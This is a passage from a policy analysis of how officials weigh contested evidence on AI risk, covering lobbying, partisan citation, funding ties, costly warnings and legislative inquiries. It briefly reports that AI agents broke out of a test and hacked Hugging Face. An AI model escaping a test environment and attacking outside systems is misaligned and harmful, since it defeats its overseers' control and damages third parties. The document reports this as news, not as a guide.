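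The study also doesn't show whether any of this evidence persuaded an agency, since many of the dockets haven't led to a rule. Earlier research on other subjects is mixed. In one survey, former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, and several studies found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. However, Alexander Love's study of 854 rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court.

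### Each party cites its own science

A congressional committee can choose which research to use, whereas an agency has to consider comments from all sides. Furnas, LaPira and Wang traced 424,199 scientific references in congressional committee documents and the publications of 121 ideological think tanks from 1995 to 2021 (*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, *Science*, 2025). Only 5–6% of the papers were cited by both the Democratic and the Republican side.

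That figure exaggerates the divide, because a paper cited by only one document can't be cited by both parties. To correct for this, Furnas and colleagues calculated that the overlap would be 12–13% if party made no difference. They also looked at only the papers with at least two citations. In Congress, both parties had cited 31.1% of these, against an expected 58.7%. For think tanks, the figures were 20.5% and 50.6%. The actual overlap was therefore about half what chance would produce, or a little less.

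The parties also cite different research when they write about the same policy. For example, the left-of-centre Urban Institute and the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute each published a document on the minimum wage. The first mostly cited research on how the gains and losses are distributed, and the second mostly cited research on employment. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both documents. Similarly, if one congressional office read about catastrophic risks from AI and another read about competition with China, each could write a brief that looks thorough but doesn't address the other's arguments.

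Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were also nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite any science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Some of these citations came from witnesses' written statements, so they may reflect whom a committee invited more than what its members read. Trust probably plays a part too. In a survey of about 3,500 people in and around government, including congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists, 96% of Democrats at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans.

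A follow-up by Furnas and Wang (2026), *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that bipartisan citation in economics ran at roughly half the rate expected by chance, and in computer science at only 20–25% of the expected rate. All these data end in 2021, before AI risk was a major political issue, but they don't suggest that research on AI will easily cross party lines.

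The papers that both parties cited also tended to be older and more influential among scientists, and fewer of them were preprints. AI research usually reaches officials when it is new. Preprints made up less than 2% of the papers that only one party's committees cited, but almost 42% of the research in the comments on AI. The comparison is rough because it sets all of science up to 2021 against one fast-moving field, but it suggests that officials are using AI research well before both parties have tended to accept a paper.

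Think tanks may have a practical reason to cite bipartisan research. Their documents that cited at least some of it received about 37% more citations from other policy documents, after controlling for the think tank, the topic and other differences. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because better analysts choose better papers.

### Lobbying and meetings

Most of what lobbyists tell congressional aides is never published, but American lobbyists must report each quarter how much they spent, which subjects they raised and which institutions they contacted. For July to September 2026, Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, reported spending $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Each was a quarterly record for the company. Meta spent $5.9 million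 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put total spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at $7.5 million, but the companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Nvidia also counts its spending by a different legal method from the other two, so the three totals aren't strictly comparable.

The number of lobbyists gives a better sense of how often an aide might hear from the industry. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 of them in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), more than one for every two members of Congress.

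Much of this lobbying has little to do with whether AI is dangerous. Anthropic's filing included children's online safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI's included some subjects closer to AI risk, such as cybersecurity tests of its most advanced models and safety oversight. Critics can read and answer public comments but not private conversations, so an official who learns about those tests from OpenAI's lobbyists may never hear from anyone who could dispute the company's account.

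There is less evidence on meetings than on money. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that in the second quarter Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. US lobbying filings name institutions but not individual officials, and they don't count meetings, so researchers can't use them to work out how an official's time divides between companies and civil society groups. British ministers and the European Commission publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, so researchers could attempt the calculation there.

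Even a full list of meetings wouldn't show who had been persuaded. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) says the same of spending figures, and adds that a bill's appearance in a filing doesn't show whether the company supported it. Anthropic and a rival could both list the same safety bill while one asked for stricter rules and the other for none.

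### What officials say they know

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later for *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Of these officials, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. Most thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

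The officials' opinions still changed quickly. Between the two surveys, support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. ChatGPT was released during that period. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, and they didn't ask what the officials had read. But ChatGPT, which officials could try for themselves, and the news about it plausibly influenced more of them than any risk analysis did.

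Democrats and Republicans in the survey mostly expected similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what government should do. If that is still true, giving both parties the same evidence may not bring them much closer on policy. But the second survey is more than three years old and included no one in state or federal office.

The most recent figures on federal policymakers come from a poll by the consultancy Penta Group, which Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reported in April 2026. Penta surveyed 2,060 people in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Of these, 27% said AI informed their views on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, including 69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats, and 42% named background research as one of their main uses.

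If Penta chose its 2,060 respondents at random, the 27% would rarely be off by more than two points through chance alone. But Axios doesn't explain how Penta found them and worded the questions, or how many people declined. People who answer polls may also be more enthusiastic about software than their colleagues.

Penta also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *AI Policy Landscape Presentation* (2025) promotes tools that track who influences a client's audience, and clients may want more tracking if they think policymakers have a new source of advice. The same slides describe policymakers' use of AI as "very limited". The most common use was language translation, at 51%, which suggests that many respondents worked in Brussels rather than Washington. The slides don't give a sample size or method either, so they can't confirm the rise from 17% to 27%. The poll is reasonable evidence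 that many federal policymakers use AI for research, but weak evidence of how fast their reliance is growing.

### Chatbots as summarisers of the dispute

An official who asks a chatbot whether AI is dangerous gets an answer from a product whose maker has an interest in the question. The official would expect a human adviser with such an interest to declare it, though the interest doesn't prove that the chatbot's answers favour the company.

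There seems to be no published test of how chatbots summarise the dispute over AI risk for policymakers. The study of public comments offers some indirect evidence, because the researchers had to check the output of the models they used. Gemini 2.5 Flash was good at finding citations, but it identified only 65% of the commenters' affiliations, and about a quarter of the affiliations it returned were wrong. That is worrying for officials who rely on the name behind a report, although Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025 and newer ones probably do better. Claude Opus 5's high-confidence identifications of sources were correct in 620 of the 623 cases the researchers checked.

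Neither task required a model to decide which sources belong in a summary or how much space each deserves. Several things could skew those choices. A chatbot that searches the web can read preprints and company websites but may not get past a journal's paywall. Tran and colleagues suggest that free access is one reason commenters cite so many preprints, and it could affect chatbots in the same way. A chatbot might also describe a finding as widely supported because it found ten articles that all repeat one METR measurement. Asking "why do experts fear AI?" could also turn up different sources than asking "are fears about AI exaggerated?"

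An office could check for these problems in an afternoon. Staff could put both questions to several companies' chatbots, list the sources behind each answer and see whether the best-known work on each side appears. Agreement among the chatbots isn't strong confirmation, because their makers train them on much of the same text. Staff should also check whether each answer keeps the definitions used in its sources. A summary that gives experts' forecast for human-level AI as "between 2028 and 2050" has probably merged forecasts of two different events.

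## How should officials treat a source that has money or a cause at stake?

Nearly all the sources behind a chatbot's summary gain something if officials believe them, so an official who refused to read any source with a stake would miss nearly all of the relevant analysis.

Critics accuse the labs of exaggerating the danger, either to advertise their models or to win rules that suit them. They accuse companies that downplay the danger of copying the tobacco and oil industries, which paid to cast doubt on research that threatened their sales. They also point out that safety non-profits share funders and staff with one another, and sometimes with a lab. Much of this argument peaked in September 2026.

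### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives in a race to build AI that improves itself. In a thread on X, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt" (International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Both men said current models couldn't kill everyone.

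Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 caused much less alarm in Congress than Coxon did. Fortune (2026) attributes the difference to the lack of a public backlash against AI in 2023 for Hinton's warning to build on. Coxon also spoke up soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore weak evidence that his argument was better than Hinton's.

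Congress reacted within a day. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Senator Bernie Sanders called a bipartisan briefing. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members, mostly Democrats, who wanted urgent action. But one senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

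On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Altman also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares until 2027, citing safety.

Two days later President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" (Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*). Vice President Vance called the lab chiefs' pleas for regulation a "Trojan horse". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, spoke of an "orchestrated media campaign" (Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning*).

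Other Republicans distrusted the companies but took the danger seriously. Senator Ted Cruz opposed relaxing antitrust rules for AI companies and said that anyone about to destroy the world could simply choose not to. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, told an audience not to trust anything the industry's leaders said, and asked in the same speech for time to make the right decision.

Journalists then looked into who was paying for the warnings. On 17 September, Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warned about AI. The Lever, an investigative outlet, also looked at who was funding lawmakers. In an article carried by Truthout, it found that AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors had given outsized support to the five members of the House Democrats' AI commission.

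Legislators wanted briefings. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified one for all senators. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, had planned to meet one representative, but about six came through the room, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying he used to struggle to get their attention.

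Sanders held his briefing on 16 September. The speakers he announced were Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). None of them is known for doubting the danger, and Tegmark leads an advocacy group. Senator John Kennedy was the only Republican who came, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). He said that even a 1% chance that AI, as a superior species, would endanger humanity was worth taking seriously.

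### Are the labs' warnings marketing?

Sacks had been making this accusation for more than a year. In May 2025 he said that mass job losses and a loss of control over AI were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic was hyping them beyond the evidence (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). That October he accused the company of seeking regulatory capture, or steering regulation towards the interests of the companies it is meant to control (Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025)).

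His reasoning is plausible. If every new model needed government approval, a large lab could afford the lawyers and the delay, while a start-up might not survive them. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, adds that Anthropic sells access to closed models, so suspicion of open ones hurts its competitors. In September Sacks suggested that the labs also want an antitrust exemption, which would let them form a cartel, and a government approval process, which could protect them from product-liability suits after a damaging cyberattack.

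Some evidence fits this account. Truthout reports that Anthropic supported a California safety law only after helping to weaken some of its main safeguards. After years of warnings, investors still valued the company at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. But a company that sincerely feared AI might try to amend a bill it thought was badly drafted, and investors may have bought the shares in spite of the warnings.

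Mowshowitz replies that the labs discourage their own staff from talking about extinction, so the most worried employees feel they must resign before speaking. A company that profited from fear would presumably let them talk. Coxon similarly wrote that many executives sound more frightened in private than in the press. This argument is a good answer to the claim that labs simply spread fear to sell models, but a weaker one to Sacks, because a company seeking favourable rules might want a careful message from its chief executive and silence from everyone else.

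### Is the industry manufacturing doubt?

Casper et al. and Hiscott have compared what AI companies say now with what tobacco and oil companies said in the past. The tobacco companies were dishonest because they paid for public doubt about a danger that their own researchers had told them was real, not merely because they asked for more evidence. To show that an AI company was doing the same, someone would need to find it privately estimating a high risk while publicly describing the risk as low. No document showing this seems to have come out. The closest thing is Coxon's recollection of private conversations, which mostly concerns people who already say in public that AI is dangerous.

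There is better evidence that one industry group has hidden its role in public messages. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future, the largest political fund backing light regulation of AI. A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The Midas Project, a watchdog, also caught the group paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had done this without its knowledge. Reporters later connected Build American AI to two X accounts, one mocking people who fear AI and the other posing as a violent opponent of it.

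Safety groups also pay for persuasion, including videos, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Paying for a message is ordinary politics, but an official has good reason to distrust a group that disguises who is speaking. That distrust doesn't settle how dangerous AI is. Many people who think the danger is small have no obvious stake in the industry, including most of the superforecasters in the 2023 experiment on disagreement about AI risk.

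### Do the safety groups share funders and staff?

Sources often have money or a cause at stake. The most detailed accusation comes from amuse, a commentator who supports Sacks. In *Follow the Power*, amuse writes that three people from advocacy or research groups shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charity associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, had recommended more than $2 million for that project in 2025. Tallinn had also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. The article concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post.

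METR's critics focus on personal ties. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), relaying the New York Post, notes that METR grew out of an organisation led by Amodei's former housemate. It adds that Amodei's sister is married to Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and founded Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety research. The older Politico report *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found that Open Philanthropy was also paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. An aide who asks a colleague about a safety report may therefore be asking someone paid by the report's funder.

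Some published figures are less useful. A report by the Bull Moose Project put spending by a network of donors around Coefficient Giving at $5.9 billion, and the network's donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth as much. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's coverage of these numbers deceptive. The Post's article also quoted the head of Build American AI, who has an interest of his own.

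Shared funding has an innocent explanation, since someone who fears AI might invest in the lab that seems most careful and also fund groups to watch it. Tallinn's grants would be a poor way to enrich Anthropic, because the AI Futures Project has called for an industry-wide pause, which would stop Anthropic from releasing better models. Even so, officials should be cautious about treating one donor's grantees as independent of one another.

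| Subject | On record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It lobbies for AI safety rules and funds a group that promotes them | It warns about AI in order to shut out rivals |
| Leading the Future | OpenAI's president and investors in OpenAI fund it | Its donors know that AI is dangerous and want to hide it |
| AI Futures Project | Tallinn's charity funds it, and Tallinn invested early in Anthropic | Its forecasts serve Anthropic |
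| Coxon | The Wall Street Journal published the story 18 minutes before his post, and a communications firm sought interviews for him | Somebody else planned his resignation |

A source's ties matter most when a reader has to take its word for something. Anyone can recalculate a figure from published data, whoever paid for the analysis. But when METR reports that Anthropic redacted its most informative evidence, an official has to rely on METR's description of what was hidden, and can reasonably ask about any friendship between the two organisations.

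### What the super PACs spent

A super PAC is an American political fund that can spend unlimited money supporting or opposing candidates, as long as it doesn't coordinate with their campaigns. Two networks of AI super PACs competed in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The spending figures below are CNBC's, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

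| | Leading the Future | Public First and other groups for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($50 million); Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million to Public First Action, a linked non-profit); Amodei ($1 million) |
| Primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| General election, in filings as of 20 October | About $8 million | $6.9 million |

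The groups that wanted stricter rules spent more on candidates in total, which the phrase "industry super PACs" tends to obscure. Anthropic (2026) states that nobody may use its $40 million to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic's money frees other donors' money for elections. Truthout says Anthropic gave most of Public First Action's funds, which looks too high if the group's own figures are right. The group claimed to have raised $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

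More than a quarter of the money went to one congressional race. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future also failed in the competitive general election where it spent the most. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, it spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate in that state who lost.

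It is harder to establish what the donors wanted. The Lever thought the money given to members of the Democrats' AI commission "seems intended" to shape the party's policy. That may be true, but one of those members, Ted Lieu, was promoting a bill to make AI companies install a kill switch. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's executives were calling for federal safety rules in October while Leading the Future spent millions on candidates who opposed restrictions. OpenAI replied that the Brockmans had given money to the fund in a personal capacity. By then they had dropped plans to give a second $25 million, and Brockman told staff that the fund had become a distraction.

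Officials also can't see where all the money went. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### Cheap warnings and costly ones

A warning from a source with a stake in the issue is informative if the source would probably have kept quiet had there been no danger. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. A company would have a 60% chance of warning about it if it were real and a 50% chance if it were not, because warnings also bring attention and perhaps rules that help the company. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2, so the warning should raise the official's estimate only to about 12%.

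Now suppose the speaker would lose a job and a large amount of stock by giving the warning. Fewer people would give it even if the danger were real, so the probability of a warning in that case might be 0.4. If few people would give that much up for a false alarm, the probability of a warning when there is no danger might be 0.05. The ratio is then 8, and belief in the danger should rise from 10% to 47%.

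Resigning shows that a researcher is sincere, but she can still be wrong, and those numbers hold only if that is unlikely. The 0.4 could come from an 80% chance that she comes to believe in a real danger and a 50% chance that she then resigns over it. To get 0.05 with the same 50% chance of resigning, her chance of coming to believe in a danger that doesn't exist must be only 10%. If she picks up her colleagues' fears and that chance is really 40%, the 0.05 becomes 0.2 and the ratio falls from 8 to 2.

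| Warning | Probability if danger is real | Probability if not | Ratio | Belief, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Costly, from someone seldom mistaken | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 47% |
| Costly, from someone often mistaken | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 18% |

The number of people who could have resigned matters too. If each of 1,000 researchers has a 0.4% chance of resigning in public when the danger is real and a 0.05% chance when it isn't, the ratio for any one of them is still 8. But the chance that at least one resigns is 98% in the first case and 39% in the second, so learning only that somebody has resigned gives a ratio of about 2.5. Several resignations would be much stronger evidence than one, provided the people who left hadn't persuaded each other.

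### Which kind are the labs' warnings?

Observers disagree about this mainly because they disagree about how much people lose by giving a warning. Sacks thinks that labs gain from warning, so he would put the ratio for Amodei's essay close to 1. Mowshowitz sees researchers giving up good jobs and companies silencing their staff, and would presumably put it much higher. They are partly talking about different people. An employee who resigns loses his pay, while a chief executive who calls for an industry-wide slowdown asks his rivals to share the losses. Sacks had a fair point when he told the labs that they could slow down without anyone's permission. A lab that stopped alone would give up far more than one that published an essay. Altman also gave up more than an essay requires when he postponed OpenAI's share sale, if safety was the real reason.

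Coxon's own case is mixed. He gave up his equity, which may not have been much after only four months at Anthropic, and the pay and shares he would have earned by staying. The Daily Wire doubts that someone so new could be much of a whistleblower. He had spent about three years at the two labs altogether, which is long enough to learn what colleagues believe but less useful for proving misconduct. The communications firm and the newspaper story show that he planned the publicity, as people who resign in protest often do, but that planning doesn't reduce what he gave up by resigning.

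When interested people admit something that doesn't help them, officials can also give that admission more weight than their usual arguments. When WIRED asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet." A man trying to damage the company would have been tempted to answer differently. Hubinger, who still works there, wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Sacks accepted that losing control of AI is a legitimate worry, although he opposes the rules that people usually propose for it.

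### What happens when sources disclose their interests

Disclosure should help readers make these adjustments, but the best-known test suggests that they make them crudely. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American doctors summaries of trials of invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (a government agency), or no one as the funder.

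The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones and were more willing to prescribe drugs from the better trials. But the odds that they would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had paid for the trial as when the government agency had. The difference was similar for weak and rigorous trials.

Some discount makes sense, since industry-funded studies reach favourable conclusions more often. But the discount should shrink as the methods improve, because a sponsor has less room to influence the result of a large randomised trial than that of a small, loosely run one. A legislator who treated AI labs' research as these doctors treated drug research would discount a careful test of an AI model as heavily as a press release, and the lab would then have less reason to pay for the careful test.

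Disclosure can also change how the source behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some of the advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and their average suggestion was about $24 instead of about $20. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate, so their guesses were less accurate.

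No comparable experiment seems to have shown legislators or civil servants the same report with only the funder changed. Doberstein's study of Canadian policy analysts comes closest, but analysts associate a name such as the Fraser Institute with politics and reputation as well as money. Doctors also read drug trials as part of their job, while few officials have read many evaluations of AI models. Officials might discount a lab's report too much, as the doctors did, or too little, as the people guessing the coins did.

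An office could reduce both mistakes by asking every source who funded its analysis, which policies would benefit the funder, and which claims someone without that interest has checked. Staff could then discount unchecked claims heavily and checked ones only slightly. METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report would count as a check on the company, but staff should first ask which of the company's figures METR was able to verify.

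## What happened when legislatures had to weigh opposed experts?

Parliamentary committees question witnesses in public and publish their conclusions, so outsiders can check how members treated sources who had a financial interest or a cause to promote. Two British committees and the state of California left unusually full records of what they did when experts contradicted each other about AI.

### The House of Lords and the warnings of catastrophe

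In July 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, began an inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Members heard 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence and took advice from Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist. Their report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), appeared the following February. The witnesses disagreed about the largest risks:

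| Witness | Position | What they told the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Computer scientist at Berkeley | Language models were "a piece of the puzzle" of superintelligence, and he couldn't be certain that the missing pieces would take more than 20 years |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, and an investor in AI companies before his appointment | The government should deal with national security risks before it thought about opportunities |
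| Phil Blunsom | Chief scientist at Cohere, which builds language models | He saw no strong existential risk from language models |
| Oxford Internet Institute | University researchers | Existential risk would require "meaningfully different" abilities from those that models had |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Venture capital firm | Large companies could use speculative claims about risk to win a protected cartel |

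The committee treated catastrophe and extinction as separate questions. It used the definition of a catastrophe in the government's National Risk Register, which is more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. Most of the evidence suggested that AI was unlikely to cause one within three years, and the committee agreed, though it would not rule one out. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said that scientists had agreed on warning signs for pandemics but not for an AI catastrophe. Members called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the government's new AI Safety Institute to publish a list of warning signs as an immediate priority. They also wanted compulsory safety tests for the most powerful models, because they thought it naïve to rely on promises from a few companies.

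The committee was much more dismissive of existential risk. The executive summary calls concerns about it "exaggerated", a word that doesn't appear in the report's discussion of the subject. There, the committee wrote that it was "highly likely" that no existential risk would materialise within a decade, and called the likelihood a "remote chance". On the standard scale used by British intelligence analysts, "highly likely" means roughly 80–90% and "remote chance" means at most 5%. The first phrase would then leave a 10–20% chance of an existential disaster within ten years, and few people would call concern about that exaggerated. The committee gave no percentages for either phrase, so a reader can't tell which figure it had in mind.

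The committee also did not explain why it found Blunsom more convincing than Russell. This may be partly because it had chosen to examine the next three years. Russell was talking about what might happen over 20, and he agreed that current models couldn't make and carry out long-term plans. Both men could therefore be right about the period the committee was studying. Their real disagreement was about the longer term, and the committee said only that it hoped concern about this would decline as understanding grew.

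### The charge that incumbents wanted favourable rules

Members were more receptive to the accusation of regulatory capture. They heard it from Andreessen Horowitz and from Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who spoke of "a very serious danger". They also cited the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The committee concluded that the risk was "real and growing".

It recognised that organisations might gain from either emphasising or downplaying risk, but it didn't discuss how far the accusation benefited the people making it. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, which would benefit from lighter rules. Lawrence is a more persuasive witness on this point because his professorship is named after DeepMind, one of the incumbents.

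The incumbents' evidence doesn't fit the accusation very well. When the committee reported that a catastrophe within three years was unlikely, the sources it cited included Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Companies that wanted to frighten Parliament into protecting them might be expected to claim the opposite. But they might have had a reason to play down the dangers of products already on sale while stressing those of future models, especially open ones that anybody could download and modify. The committee reported that Microsoft and Google wanted more guardrails for powerful open models, and it recommended that new rules not stifle low-risk ones.

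The committee responded to the danger of capture mostly by asking the government to change its procedures. It wanted officials to seek systematic criticism of their policies from outsiders, measure how new rules would affect competition, and get more technical training so that they would depend less on a few private experts. Members also asked about Hogarth's investments, questioning him in public and the department's most senior civil servant in private. They found no suggestion of a link between his investments and government policy, but asked that future appointees publicly confirm within six months that they had dealt with any conflicts of interest.

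The members also judged McLean's claims separately, accepting what she said about warning signs but not her assurance that the government's work on AI remained balanced. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, thought ministers had gone into a "tunnel" of safety and security. The committee listed several projects that supported McLean's view but also noted that in 2023 the government had disbanded two advisory boards with broader remits. It sided with Hall and called for more attention to the opportunities from AI.

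The government replied in May 2024. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, wrote back that ministers had still done too little to protect competition and guard against capture, as Computer Weekly reported.

### How the Lords' judgement looks now

The three-year period ends in early 2027, and AI has not caused a catastrophe on the scale the committee defined. This is only weak evidence that the committee was right about the level of risk. Three years without a catastrophe had a 99% probability for someone who put the risk at 1% and a 90% probability for someone who put it at 10%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favor of the lower estimate.

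The committee also expected language models to make existing crimes easier at first, rather than introduce new kinds of danger. That was a fair description of the next two years, but it fits less well with the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which no criminal had asked OpenAI's agents to carry out. The committee had allowed for something like this, since it listed loss of control among the ways models could cause harm and warned that their abilities might improve suddenly.

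Its call for compulsory testing has held up better than its dismissal of existential risk, but governments have not acted on that call. In September 2026 another parliamentary committee found that developers' dealings with the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, were still voluntary.

### California's opposed letters

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 before he asked for an expert review. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage, to be able to shut a model down, and to get an independent audit every year.

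In August 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to the state's leaders in support of the bill, which they called the bare minimum for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, argued against it in Fortune. She said it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, and so discourage companies from releasing the open models that academics and small firms depend on. Academics from the University of California made a similar case in an open letter.

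The labs also disagreed with one another. OpenAI opposed the bill and said safety rules should come from the federal government. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company was not certain. More than 100 current and former employees of the labs supported the bill.

The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not claim that Hinton and Bengio were wrong about the danger. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether people were using a model for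 something risky. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

Newsom therefore mainly disputed how much harm the bill would prevent, rather than how likely the harm was. This let him veto the bill without choosing between two groups of eminent computer scientists.

### How the working group chose its evidence

Newsom asked Li to lead an expert group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Supporters of SB 1047 had reason to object, because Li had campaigned against the bill a month earlier and Andreessen Horowitz, one of its leading opponents, had invested in her start-up, World Labs. None of the leaders had helped write the letter supporting the bill. The people who wrote the group's report all came from the leaders' own institutions, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie.

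The leaders consulted people who disagreed with them. In March 2025, they sent a draft to 24 outside reviewers, including Bengio and Lessig, who had signed the letter for the bill, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. None was listed as working for an AI company. The group also collected comments through a form and used a chapter of the final report to describe the criticisms and the changes it had made. Reviewing a draft doesn't mean endorsing it, so the list of reviewers doesn't show that the two sides had come to agree.

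The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) explain that a field such as medicine can give priority to randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is too immature for this. They therefore counted many other things as evidence, including computer simulations, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and the history of other technologies. The report is less strict than Rishi Bommasani's earlier call for a high evidentiary standard, since it accepts that officials can act on predictions as well as on observed harms.

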